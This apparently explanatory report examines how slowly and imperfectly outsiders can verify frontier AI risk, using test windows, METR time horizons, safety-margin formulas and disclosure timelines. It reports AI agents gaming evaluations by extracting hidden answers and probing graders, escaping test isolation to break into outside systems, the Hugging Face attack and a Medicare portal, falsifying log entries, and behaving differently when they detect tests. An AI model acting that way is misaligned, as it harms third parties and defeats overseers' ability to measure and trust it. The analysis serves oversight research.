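The list is only a rough guide. Miclchen used Claude Opus 4.6 to compile it and checked only some of the entries. Many developers also disclose no testing period. The evaluators' tasks differed too. SecureBio, for example, tested GPT-5.5 only on biology and biosecurity, while METR tests how well models work on their own.

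Even so, the periods are short by the industry's own standards. The European code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks and testing methods. The testing of GPT-5 came closest to that. METR received its first version of the model on 10 July 2025 and gave OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, had one week with Claude Opus 4.5, including at least two or three days of red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave).

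Extra staff would let an evaluator do more in the time it has, but would not give it more time, because the developer sets the launch date. The developer also often supplies an early version of the model, which may differ from the one it releases. A three-day test is therefore poor evidence that verification has become faster. AISI had less time with Claude Opus 4.6 than with Claude Opus 4.5 three months earlier, and would probably have needed to be more than twice as efficient to learn as much about the newer model.

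The public often waits longer than the developer for results. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and AISI published its findings on 28 September, so some customers could use the model for up to 25 days before the public could read AISI's assessment. These dates do not show how long AISI's tests took or when OpenAI learned the results.

### How tests expire

Evaluators also have to replace their tests as models improve. A test can measure a model only if the model completes some tasks and fails others. Once the model completes nearly all of them, the test is saturated, and evaluators can tell that the model is at least good enough for the hardest tasks but not how much better it is. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems that Epoch AI introduced in July 2025, was saturated about 14 months later.

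METR's time horizons are reaching the same limit, because only five of its 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. The uncertainty becomes large even for shorter horizons. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but the model solved some of the hardest tasks, and the margin of error ran from five to 66 hours. Lee (2026) observed in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR could tell the model was better than its predecessors but not by how much.

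METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 exposed a different weakness. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In others it hid code in its interim submissions to find out how METR would mark the final one. METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

- about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, with a margin of error from 5 to 40 hours
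- about 71 hours if METR discards those attempts, with a margin from 13 to 11,400 hours
- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for measuring honest work but may understate what the model could do for someone who did not care how it got results. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, which corresponds to about 18 months of progress at one doubling every four months. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, so it relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores shared by OpenAI, the model's developer, when it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

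Paying for new tasks would help. Suppose METR wanted 20 tasks that each take a professional 40 hours, and had three people attempt each one to time it. The attempts alone would take 2,400 hours of skilled work, or 60 people working for a week, and designing the tasks and closing loopholes would take more time. The new tasks would raise the ceiling from 16 hours to 40. If horizons double every four months, models that had reached the old ceiling would reach the new one a little over five months later. Evaluators therefore need to keep building tests, which become more expensive as they get longer.

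### The shortage of assessors

METR, a small nonprofit, announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It takes no payment for assessing companies, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free use of their models. In June it was pleased with its recruitment, but its head, Beth Barnes, has since said it is struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. She worries that the number of people able to evaluate frontier models independently is not growing fast enough.

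Verification is difficult partly because it requires a wide range of skills. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs to match every role on the development team, because it can't audit work that none of its members understand. Auditing a whole developer would therefore require people who understand how the company trains its models, monitors its agents and secures its computers. These are largely the people developers want to employ, and Barnes previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Governments that want to build their own testing bodies have to recruit from the same small group.

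Broader access to models increases the demand for evaluators. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access comparable to that of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Placing teams of the same size at Google, Meta and OpenAI would require another 18 people.

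## When a slow check is still good enough

A slow check is good enough only if the safety margin is wide. The width needed depends on how fast the capability grows and how old the evidence gets before the next result.

### Growth between two results

Let T be the time in which a capability doubles and L the longest verification lag, both in months. The capability doubles L/T times during the lag, so it grows by a factor of:

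2^(L/T)

Suppose auditors examine a developer once a year and each audit takes three months, so L is 12 + 3 = 15 months. A capability that doubles every four months would double 3.75 times in that period, growing about 13-fold. The table compares this schedule with two faster ones, using METR's slowest and fastest estimates of the doubling time and the safer estimate of about four months.

| Schedule | Longest lag | Growth if T is 196 days | Growth if T is 4 months | Growth if T is 89 days |
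|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly, three months per audit | 15 months | 5 times | 13 times | 35 times |
| Every six months, two months per check | 8 months | 2.4 times | 4 times | 6.7 times |
| Quarterly, one month per check | 4 months | 1.5 times | 2 times | 2.6 times |

An 11-day error in the doubling time matters little when growth is slow but a great deal when it is fast. With a doubling time of 207 days instead of 196, growth over 15 months is 4.6-fold instead of 5-fold. With a doubling time of 100 days instead of 89, growth over the same period is 24-fold instead of 35-fold.

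Checking more often helps more than checking faster. If the yearly auditors could publish on the day they started, a capability that doubles every four months would still grow eightfold before their next findings. If they kept taking three months but started a new audit every quarter, the capability would grow only 2.8 times between the start of one audit and the publication of the next. They would, however, have to do four times as many audits.

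### From growth to a safety margin

Suppose, for illustration, that a regulator considers a model dangerous once it has an even chance of completing software tasks that take a person 40 hours. With yearly audits and a four-month doubling time, task length would grow about 13-fold before the next finding, so the limit for relying on the old result is 40 hours divided by 13, or about three hours. If the developer's best model measured two hours, its successors would reach only about 27 hours by the next finding, and the old result would still be good enough. If it measured six hours, its successors would pass 40 hours after about 11 months, four months before the next finding. With quarterly checks, the limit would be 20 hours.

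The same formula, turned round, gives the longest lag a regulator can accept. If D is the danger threshold and M the measured value, then:

L ≤ T × log2(D/M)

The logarithm counts the doublings between the two. For example, a model measured at five hours is three doublings short of 40 hours. If each doubling takes four months, the result lasts 12 months. Auditors who need three months would have to start the next audit within nine.

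This treats the measured value as exact, which it never is. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a margin of error from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A regulator would have about a year before the horizon reached 40 hours if the central figure were right, but less than four months if the upper figure were. In METR's (2026) notes on the limits of the measure, one of its main authors reported having no idea whether the true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. METR (2026) calculates such margins by repeating the estimate many times on random samples of its groups of tasks, the tasks within them and the model's attempts.

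For newer models, the margin of error can be as large as the whole safety margin. The range for Claude Opus 4.6 reached 66 hours, already past 40, so a regulator who relied on that upper figure could not clear the model, however quickly the check was done. Safety margins are thin partly because evaluators cannot measure the best models precisely. Better tests could keep a result valid for longer even if capabilities kept growing at the same speed.

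### The margin METR gave OpenAI

METR did this calculation more carefully in November 2025, after measuring a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR wanted to know whether anything OpenAI built in the next six months was likely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, or to acquire the resources to run on its own and evade shutdown.

METR resampled its data to get a range of plausible horizons and growth rates. It started its projections 60 days early, in case OpenAI was already using equally capable models internally. For each future date, it took the value that only 2.5% of the projections exceeded, which gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most other projection methods would stay below 20 hours, and judged that even a 20-hour horizon was too short for either danger. Six months of growth at a four-month doubling time would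 have taken the horizon to only about 7 hours 40 minutes. METR's worst case is higher because it allowed for measurement error, faster growth and unreleased models.

METR did not set a number of hours at which the danger would begin. For AI research, it reasoned that people need time to review, correct and understand code written by an AI. If this takes more than a tenth of the time they would have spent writing the code themselves, the AI cannot make them ten times faster. A tenfold speed-up would therefore require agents reliable enough to work with almost no review. METR expected that agents over the following six months would still fail at least half of tasks longer than 20 hours.

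It is hard to tell whether the projection held. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, but METR's list of horizons did not include it. The horizon METR measured for GPT-5.6 Sol in June was within the worst case if METR counts cheating attempts as failures, and far above it if METR discards them.

The projection also relied on assurances METR could not check. OpenAI said it had not suppressed the model's abilities and knew of no evidence against METR's results. METR warned that an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power could break the trend, and that it had been making such projections for only about eight months.

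### When to test again

Developers have set their own rules for when to repeat a test. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that developers' policies typically called for evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment. Some early policies called for new tests after a set increase in the computing power used for training, or after a set number of months.

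Scheduling tests by growth in computing power, rather than by calendar, matches them to the pace of development, provided that capability depends mainly on the computing power spent on training. A developer that tests after every fourfold increase might test again after three months or after two years, depending on how long the increase takes. This schedule misses improvements that come from better tools or more computing power per answer, so a time limit is a useful addition.

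Developers could instead promise to test again once a model had improved by a certain amount, but they would need to test it to find out whether it had. METR ran into a version of this problem when it concluded that further "incremental development" beyond GPT-5 was safe, defining incremental as an improvement no greater than the one from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5. It later decided that this was circular and that such forecasts should refer to calendar time or computing power.

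Anthropic has since built its safety policy around risk reports on the whole company, which it published in February and August 2026. METR's review of the August report came out 16 weeks after the newest evidence it covered. If Anthropic publishes a report every six months and outside reviews keep the same lag, the newest reviewed evidence will be nearly ten months old before each new review appears. If capabilities double every four months, they would grow about fivefold in that time. A check that slow would be good enough for a danger several doublings away. But METR found that Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research, which suggests that this danger is closer than that.

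### Limits of the formula

A time horizon measures capability at certain kinds of work, and it is a poor substitute for a measure of risk. METR's time horizons for computer tasks that depend on vision are 40 to 100 times shorter than its horizons for software tasks, so a regulator who knows how far a model is from being dangerous in software knows little about its dangers in other areas.

The 50% success rate is also arbitrary. A criminal who can attack a thousand companies may be content to succeed against ten of them, but an agent trying to avoid detection for months would need to make almost no mistakes. METR could not calculate a horizon at 99% success with its current tests, because it would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths and has only 228 in total.

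A change in measurement method can move a result across a regulator's threshold. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time for the time horizons of models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. If a model has a horizon of five hours, its successors would be expected to reach 34 hours after 15 months at the old rate and 56 hours at the new one. A regulator with a 40-hour threshold would therefore have cleared the developer for the full 15 months in December but refused in February, even if nothing about the developer had changed.

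The formula also assumes steady progress, but models improve in steps. If a developer's next model is four times as capable as its last, eight months' worth of growth arrives in a day. To leave room for one such jump on top of the trend, the regulator with yearly audits would have to lower its limit from three hours to about 45 minutes. Growth might also speed up permanently. According to METR's notes, there is a good argument that horizons will eventually grow faster than exponentially, but little data on how much faster. In a forecasting model by the group AI Futures, changing this assumption alone can move the arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

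But the formula is too pessimistic for a single model. Capability doubles every four months across new models, while a released model improves only as people find better ways to use it. METR's change of software, for example, changed o3's horizon by a factor of 1.2, about a month of progress between models. METR also let GPT-5.1-Codex-Max use up to 32 million tokens per task and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million, though larger budgets kept helping in AISI's simulated network attacks.

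A regulator can rely on a test of a particular model for much longer than on an assessment of its developer, as long as the model's safeguards and permissions stay the same. A year-old test of a chatbot that is still on sale may be sound, but it is weak evidence about the agents the developer's own staff use, because those probably run on a newer model.

### Why a speed mismatch does not prove a widening gap

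People often go from the observation that AI changes faster than regulators respond to the conclusion that the gap between capability and control is widening. The conclusion does not follow. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, show why with some simple algebra. They write C_AI for the capabilities that need controlling and C_control for the combined ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to control them. The gap G is C_AI minus C_control. Over any period it changes by:

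ΔG = ΔC_AI − ΔC_control

Here Δ means "the change in". The equation includes the size of the changes on each side but not how often they happen.

Suppose a developer upgrades its agents every month, and each upgrade adds one point to the control they require. The developer strengthens its safeguards only twice a year, by six points each time. The gap grows for six months and then closes, so it doesn't widen in the long run. If the safeguards had ten points to spare at the start, they are adequate throughout, even though they always lag behind. If the developer adds only four points each time, that margin shrinks by two points every half-year and eventually runs out.

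Some safeguards don't need to change as AI becomes more capable. If an agent can read a database but not write to it, a more capable successor with the same permissions can't directly alter the records either. Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that a developer can postpone deployment until its safeguards are ready. But a gap that stays the same may have been dangerous from the beginning.

This is a point about logic, and Sienicki and Sienicki offer no measurements of whether the gap is actually widening. They say that repeated delays become worrying when developers deploy important changes before anyone can assess or contain their effects, and that researchers have to establish case by case whether this is happening. By that test, the incidents of summer 2026, in which models broke into other companies' systems during evaluations, are better evidence of a problem than any comparison of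 speeds.

### The economics of scarce verification

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give a reason to expect the gap to widen. They consider the whole economy and compare what it costs to have an AI agent do a task with what it costs a person to check the result. The cost of the agent falls as computing power and data become more plentiful. The cost of checking is, in their model:

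cost = w × f / s

Here w is an expert's pay, f is the time before a mistake becomes apparent, and s is the expert's experience. A programmer learns of some coding errors within milliseconds, but an investor may need years to find out that a start-up was a bad bet. More computing power does not lower the cost of checking. So as agents become cheaper, companies give them more work that nobody can afford to check.

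Catalini and colleagues then estimate how much of this work goes wrong. In simpler notation than theirs:

X = (1 − a) × (1 − v) × N

Suppose agents do N units of work, people can affordably verify a share v of it, and a measures how closely the agents follow what people want, from 0 to 1. The amount of unverified work that doesn't follow what people want is then X = N(1 − v)(1 − a). If N is 100, v is 60%, and a is 0.9, X is 4. Doubling the agents' work raises X to 8, and if v also falls to 30%, X rises to 14. Companies may accept this because the work looks fine at first and other people bear part of the cost when it fails.

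The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that verification needs human time, which is partly a matter of definition. Once people automate a check, such as a software test, Catalini and colleagues count it as ordinary production instead of verification, so verification includes only what people alone can do. But in practice, automating checks is one of the main ways verification could keep up.

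They consider using one AI to check another, but warn that the two may share blind spots, so that the checker accepts the other's plausible mistakes. They assume this effect is large. METR's experience with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a little more encouraging. METR used OpenAI's GPT-5 to look for cheating in 385 of the newer model's attempts. GPT-5 flagged 27, and METR's staff confirmed 14 of them. The same monitor had caught 95% of known cases of cheating by other models, so METR's staff could concentrate on a small fraction of the attempts, even though both models came from the same developer. But a test on known cases cannot show how often both models would miss something that people have also missed.

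People also don't have to check every piece of work. If 1% of an agent's actions are faulty, checking about 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one fault, whether the agent has taken ten thousand actions or ten million. Verification can therefore keep up with rapidly growing output. Sampling doesn't work for rare disasters. If one action in a million is catastrophic, the same 95% chance requires about three million checks. Catalini and colleagues' argument is therefore more convincing for the severe, unusual failures that frontier safety laws address than for everyday errors.

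The model also concerns companies that check their agents' work, whereas a regulator mainly needs to know whether a developer's controls are effective. That task is smaller and need not grow in proportion to the agents' output, but it still depends on scarce experts, as METR's difficulty in hiring shows.

### No agreed measure of the gap

There is no agreed way to measure the gap, so anyone who claims that it is widening also has to say how to measure it. Sienicki and Sienicki note that putting two unrelated indices on the same scale doesn't make them comparable, and that the choice of scale affects how fast the gap appears to grow.

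Whether evaluators are keeping pace with AI capabilities can depend on how those capabilities are measured. Time horizons grow exponentially, while the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by a fairly steady 14 points a year since late 2024. If the number of qualified evaluators also rises by a steady amount each year, it is falling further and further behind time horizons but may be keeping pace with the index, even though both measure the same models.

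Regulatory progress is also hard to measure. Several indices count AI laws and government strategies, but a higher count doesn't show that anyone is safer. Banking regulators have a more useful kind of measure, which AI regulators lack. International rules set how much capital banks should hold against their risks, and auditors can check whether they hold it.

Narrower claims avoid much of this difficulty. If a developer's best model had a measured time horizon of five hours in March, danger begins at 40 hours, and horizons double every four months, then the March result is valid for one year. Critics can dispute any of those three numbers, and evaluators can test at least the measured horizon and the doubling time.

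## Why outsiders cannot see the gap between reported and actual risk

Risk calculations depend on measured values, and for many risks the only recent ones come from the developer. If those values are wrong, a regulator's conclusions may be wrong too. Reported risk can differ from actual risk because the developer's systems have changed since it tested them, because it measured them badly, or because it reported something other than what it believed. A regulator who has only the report can't tell which of these has happened, or whether any of them has.

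### Three sources of the gap

As before, R(s) is the risk a developer reported on date s, A(s) is the actual risk on that date, and A(t) is the actual risk today. Let B(s) be the developer's own private estimate on date s. Then:

A(t) − R(s) = [A(t) − A(s)] + [A(s) − B(s)] + [B(s) − R(s)]

The bracketed terms are, in order, the change in risk since the measurement, the measurement error, and the difference between what the developer believed and what it reported.

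The following figures are invented. They give the chance that a developer's systems cause a serious accident within a year.

| | Risk | Who knows the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's public report, February | 1% | everyone |
| Developer's private estimate, February | 2% | the developer |
| Actual risk, February | 3% | nobody |
| Actual risk, August | 6% | nobody |

By August the gap is five percentage points. Three come from change, one from measurement error, and one from the developer reporting a lower risk than it believed. An outsider sees only the reported 1%. A second developer might also report 1%, correctly believe it, and change nothing before August. Its gap would be zero, but its public report would look the same as the first developer's.

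Each part of the gap needs a different remedy. Penalties for false statements could make the first developer report 2% instead of 1%, which would remove one of the five percentage points. Better tests would remove another, and more frequent checks would reduce the remaining three. The parts can also cancel out. A developer that believes the risk is 5% and reports 3% has misled the public, but its report happens to be accurate if the actual risk is 3%.

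To calculate the gap, a regulator has to subtract the reported risk from the actual risk, so it needs an estimate of the actual risk that doesn't come from the developer. Regulators lack the staff, access and methods to produce one, and a regulator that could produce one would have little need for the developer's figure. The gap is also only as precise as the independent estimate. If the developer has reported a risk of 1% and outside evaluators put the risk in August between 2% and 12%, the gap could be anywhere from 1 to 11 percentage points. A second report from the developer can't replace the independent estimate, because if the developer reports 1% again in August, the risk may not have changed or the developer may have repeated an earlier mistake.

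### What a developer believes and what it reports

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report contains a small and probably innocent example of a gap between the evidence and what was reported. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6, like any less capable Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The company's models had saturated most of its autonomy tests, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met that threshold.

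METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains how Anthropic reached that result. Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they either had a different threshold in mind or became more doubtful about the model on reflection. But one of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a negative one.

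METR had a more serious objection to the survey itself. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so 15 people who each thought the chance was 40% would have produced the same result as 15 who thought it was zero. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%". It also pointed out that the survey's title and introduction revealed to employees what the company hoped to rule out, and that Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. Following up only with them would correct overestimates of risk but leave underestimates in place. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

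METR (2026) would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that arrived after the model's release. METR had tested the model itself, and during months of public use nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating research in any dangerous field. Anthropic was therefore probably right about the risk, although it hadn't shown that it was. A regulator who has to decide before a release doesn't have evidence from public use.

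Outsiders could not have found the missing answer on their own. Anthropic had mentioned the five higher answers in its system card, but METR learned about the missing one through private correspondence. METR expected Anthropic to correct the count, so it dropped that objection from an updated version of its review. Anthropic's other reports may not have been as weak. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered the same model, found that the report generally represented the evidence clearly.

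The survey also shows that B(s) is a simplification, because a company has no single belief about its risks. Nearly a third of the employees in the survey initially gave a different answer from the one Anthropic reported. A regulator who demanded the company's "real" estimate would have to specify whose estimate they wanted.

### When the developer is mistaken

A developer can report exactly what it believes and still be wrong, because its tests may not reveal how a model behaves elsewhere. *User awareness in frontier models*, a Transluce study by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, tested Claude on the same tasks while changing the user's identity. It used 280 identities, divided equally among well-known AI figures, invented people at the same organisations, celebrities, and ordinary Americans. Claude had to predict its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimate its chance of solving hard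 problems, grade answers, and handle requests that might be harmful.

With the well-known AI figures, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said it would. Its confidence fell by five points with Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character. It was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious, but 14 points more likely to treat Emily Bender's that way. Depending on who the evaluator is, they might therefore find a model more or less willing to help than a stranger would.

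Zhong and colleagues then compared how 24 models from six families responded to Askell and to ordinary users. Twenty-two were less confident with Askell, and the drop was statistically significant for 16. They also measured how often the user's identity came up in the models' reasoning. It came up in 64% of cases for the older GLM-4.6 and in less than 3% for the latest GPT and Claude models. But the rate was still 63% for Google's recent Gemini 3.5 Flash.

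The changes in behaviour are too small to overturn most safety judgments, and the researchers did not find them obviously harmful. Evaluators could avoid some of these changes by testing from ordinary accounts, since Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, shows the model the user's email address. But this wouldn't help if the model recognised the test itself. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes an earlier study by Apollo Research and the training programme MATS. The researchers used 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets and found that leading models were surprisingly good at telling tests from real conversations.

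The choice of questions can also mislead a developer. When AISI tested whether 17 text models would disclose that they were AI, the wording of the question explained 26% to 37% of the variation in their answers, while the choice of model explained 10% to 18%. A developer that tried a few similar questions could sincerely report a result that did not hold when customers worded the question differently.

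Developers can also miss incidents that have already happened. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a test that was supposed to run without internet access. Anthropic learned of this in August and disclosed it on 9 September, according to Mint's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*. The company had already used AI agents to search 141,006 test sessions for such incidents and had announced three others on 30 July. The agents missed a set of sessions that also had internet access. Anthropic found those sessions while gathering material for METR, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident Months After It Happened* (2026).

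Anthropic therefore didn't know about the incident when it released Opus 4.6 in February or when it wrote its risk reports on the model that month. METR didn't know either when it reviewed those reports in March and May. Knowing about the incident might not have changed any of their conclusions, since Anthropic's preliminary view is that it was no more severe than the other three. But a rule requiring Anthropic to disclose what it knew would not have revealed the incident in February. The request that led to its discovery came from an outside investigation, which is some evidence that such investigations can inform developers as well as outsiders.

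### How long outsiders waited

Developers disclosed several incidents in 2026 long after they had happened, and in two cases someone else made the news public first.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When others learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic model broke into outside systems | January | August | 9 September |
| OpenAI agents took over a German-language website | by June | by June, according to outside researchers | early September, from Reuters |
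| OpenAI agent entered an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | by 12 August | 10 September |
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | from 11 July | by 21 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face |

The Medicare case has the best-documented timeline, because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI agent, working on a question about medical spending, obtained non-public files from a statistics portal early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States). OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing past agent runs. OpenAI emailed the agency responsible for Medicare on 10 September. The company found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

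The delay was 83 days. For up to 54 of them, OpenAI may not have known about the incident, so its own estimate of the risk would also have been too low. For at least the last 29 days, OpenAI knew about it but the Australian government did not. A legal reporting deadline that starts at discovery could have shortened only this second period.

The government was slow too. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for tips from the public, where the message went unnoticed for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The government's own systems had failed to detect the breach, so it might never have known without OpenAI's email. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised OpenAI's delay but also wanted to know why those systems had failed, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

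The other cases show that regulators do not depend entirely on developers. KQED reported that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, noticed the attack on its own systems and announced it days before OpenAI accepted responsibility. According to a letter to OpenAI from the US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026), outside researchers found almost 20,000 posts on the German-language website by agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's. Mint reports that OpenAI had chosen not to disclose that incident. But these discoveries involved agents that left traces on someone else's computers. Outsiders have no comparable way to notice an agent that misbehaves only inside the developer's network.

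Outsiders can more easily notice change since the last measurement. METR's May review of Anthropic's February report explicitly excluded Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had already announced. A reader could tell that the evidence was old but not how much the risk had changed since.

### What investigators could establish about the Hugging Face attack

The Hugging Face attack is a good test of how much outsiders can learn once a developer gives them access. OpenAI allowed two METR employees and Redwood Research's chief scientist to investigate on its premises for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the results.

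They established that OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents in a cybersecurity test from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents' unedited reasoning suggested that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

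The investigators could also check whether OpenAI had given them most of the relevant records. They tried to trace 100 randomly chosen agent messages to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that the agents in their data had written well over 95% of the messages. This is an easy and useful check on a developer's honesty, but it works only if the list of messages is fairly complete.

OpenAI originally planned to give the investigators two days, then invited them back twice. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. On the third they received a much broader set, which brought the total to about 1,300. Wijk and colleagues say that their understanding deepened substantially on each return visit and that they significantly revised their report. Had they published after the first two days, readers would have received a less accurate account.

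Their agreement with OpenAI excluded several questions that a regulator would want to ask:

- whether the attack was part of a wider pattern of similar incidents
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how training had produced the behaviour
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether its planned fixes would help

The investigators could not question the research model themselves or search OpenAI's systems directly. Many transcripts had small gaps, and in about 7% of them agents had falsified some entries as an experiment. The falsified entries the investigators found were obvious, but they could not rule out subtler ones. They had far too much material to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though copies of that model had joined the attack. They caught it making mistakes but never caught it lying, and they weren't confident they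 would have noticed if it had lied.

Blumenthal complained, citing *The New York Times*, that OpenAI had dictated the terms and allowed the investigators data from only a single week. The investigators' account largely supports this, since OpenAI set the dates and virtually all the data came from 7 July or later. But they also reported that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, and they praised the investigation as a precedent. Both views are reasonable. OpenAI was open about the week it chose to show, but studying one week in which an attack happened cannot show how often such attacks happen. Risk depends on frequency as well as severity, so the investigators could explain the attack in detail and still say little about OpenAI's overall level of risk.

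METR estimates that a fuller investigation, which would trace such behaviour to its causes in training and check the developer's remedies, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Anthropic agreed to broader terms when it asked METR to examine Anthropic's own incidents. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* says the initial agreement ran for eight weeks and that Anthropic promised METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to staff who could share confidential information.

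### Can outsiders put limits on the gap?

Outsiders can learn something about the gap without full access. A regulator rarely needs to know its exact size. It may be enough to know that the gap is smaller than some tolerable amount, and incident reports, whistleblowers, spot checks and forecasts all provide some evidence about whether it is.

Incident reports show that a failure can happen. After the Medicare breach, nobody could reasonably claim that the chance of an OpenAI agent entering a government system was negligible. But a count of reported incidents is a poor measure of risk because it also depends on how many the developer notices. Suppose one developer has 10 incidents and detects eight, while another has 40 and detects four. If both report everything they detect, the second appears twice as safe although it had four times as many incidents. A fall in reports could mean that a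 developer's agents had improved or that its monitoring had got worse. Reports from victims help because they don't depend on the developer's monitoring or honesty, but they cover only incidents that victims notice.

Whistleblowers can reveal that a developer's staff believe one thing while the company reports another, which no outside test can show. Blumenthal quotes an OpenAI employee who told *Time* that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". If that is accurate, people in the company already knew about something the public was treating as new. But the remark doesn't include how many incidents there were or how serious they were, which is why Blumenthal asked OpenAI for a complete list. Whistleblowers may also be more worried than their colleagues, and they can't report what nobody in the company has noticed, which is why no Anthropic employee could have reported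 the January incident before August.

Random spot checks are the best of these methods for common failures, provided the samples come from everything the agent did. Anthropic's search in July left out some of the relevant sessions, so a random sample of the remaining ones would have missed the January incident too. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors need a way to sample a model when it doesn't think anyone is looking. Steinhardt was less convinced, because reviewing a random selection of past interactions doesn't help anyone anticipate new problems.

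Outsiders can check a developer's risk forecast against what happens, but for rare disasters this takes a very long time. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a serious accident at 1% every six months, and the true chance is 6%. There is a 54% chance that no accident happens in five years and the developer appears to have been right. Forecasts are usually scored by the squared difference between forecast and outcome, so until an accident happens, 1% even scores better than the correct 6%. Regulators could learn faster by pooling the records of several developers, but they would be learning from accidents the public had already lived through. Ten developers with the same forecast and the same true risk would have about six accidents in five years, instead of the one they had forecast.

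Forecasts of frequent, less serious events are more useful. A developer could predict how often its monitors will detect agents exceeding their permissions next month, and a regulator could compare the prediction with the result within weeks. This would test how well the developer understands its own systems, though the regulator would have to rely on the developer's records for the result.

Most of this evidence can establish a minimum size for the gap, but a regulator needs assurance about its maximum. In the invented example, an accident in March would suggest that 1% was too low, but it wouldn't show whether the true figure was 3%, 6% or 20%. An absence of accidents would be some reassurance, but much less than it seems. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) makes a similar point about tests, which can show that a model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks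 one.

Widespread public use is an exception. METR used it to set an upper limit when it accepted Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6. If a widely available model could automate dangerous research with little effort, someone would probably have noticed within a few months. This argument is fairly strong for capabilities that many people try to use but weak for those that only a few criminals want or that a model has no reason to reveal. It doesn't apply to a model that the developer uses only internally.

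The claim that regulators cannot know the gap between reported and actual risk is therefore too strong for ordinary failures of public products, where outsiders can often put useful bounds on it. The claim is much harder to dispute for rare disasters and unreleased models, where victims, customers and random samples provide little evidence.

### Secrecy, capability and weak institutions

More disclosure would help with only some of these problems. Rost distinguishes several reasons why an overseer may be unable to see what it oversees. When a company keeps a simple system secret, as with some software that advises American judges on sentencing, a court or legislature can solve this by making it publish the details. Disclosure is less useful if a model behaves differently under test, because the overseer may receive all the results and still not know how the model behaves elsewhere. It also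 fails if the company writes the standards, runs the tests and interprets the results, because outsiders have nothing to compare them with.

The Hugging Face investigation suggests that disclosure is more useful than this implies. The agents aimed to deceive the software that graded their work, but they often described their plans openly in their reasoning, so investigators who could read it learned a lot about their motives. Investigators will lose that advantage if newer models' reasoning reveals less.

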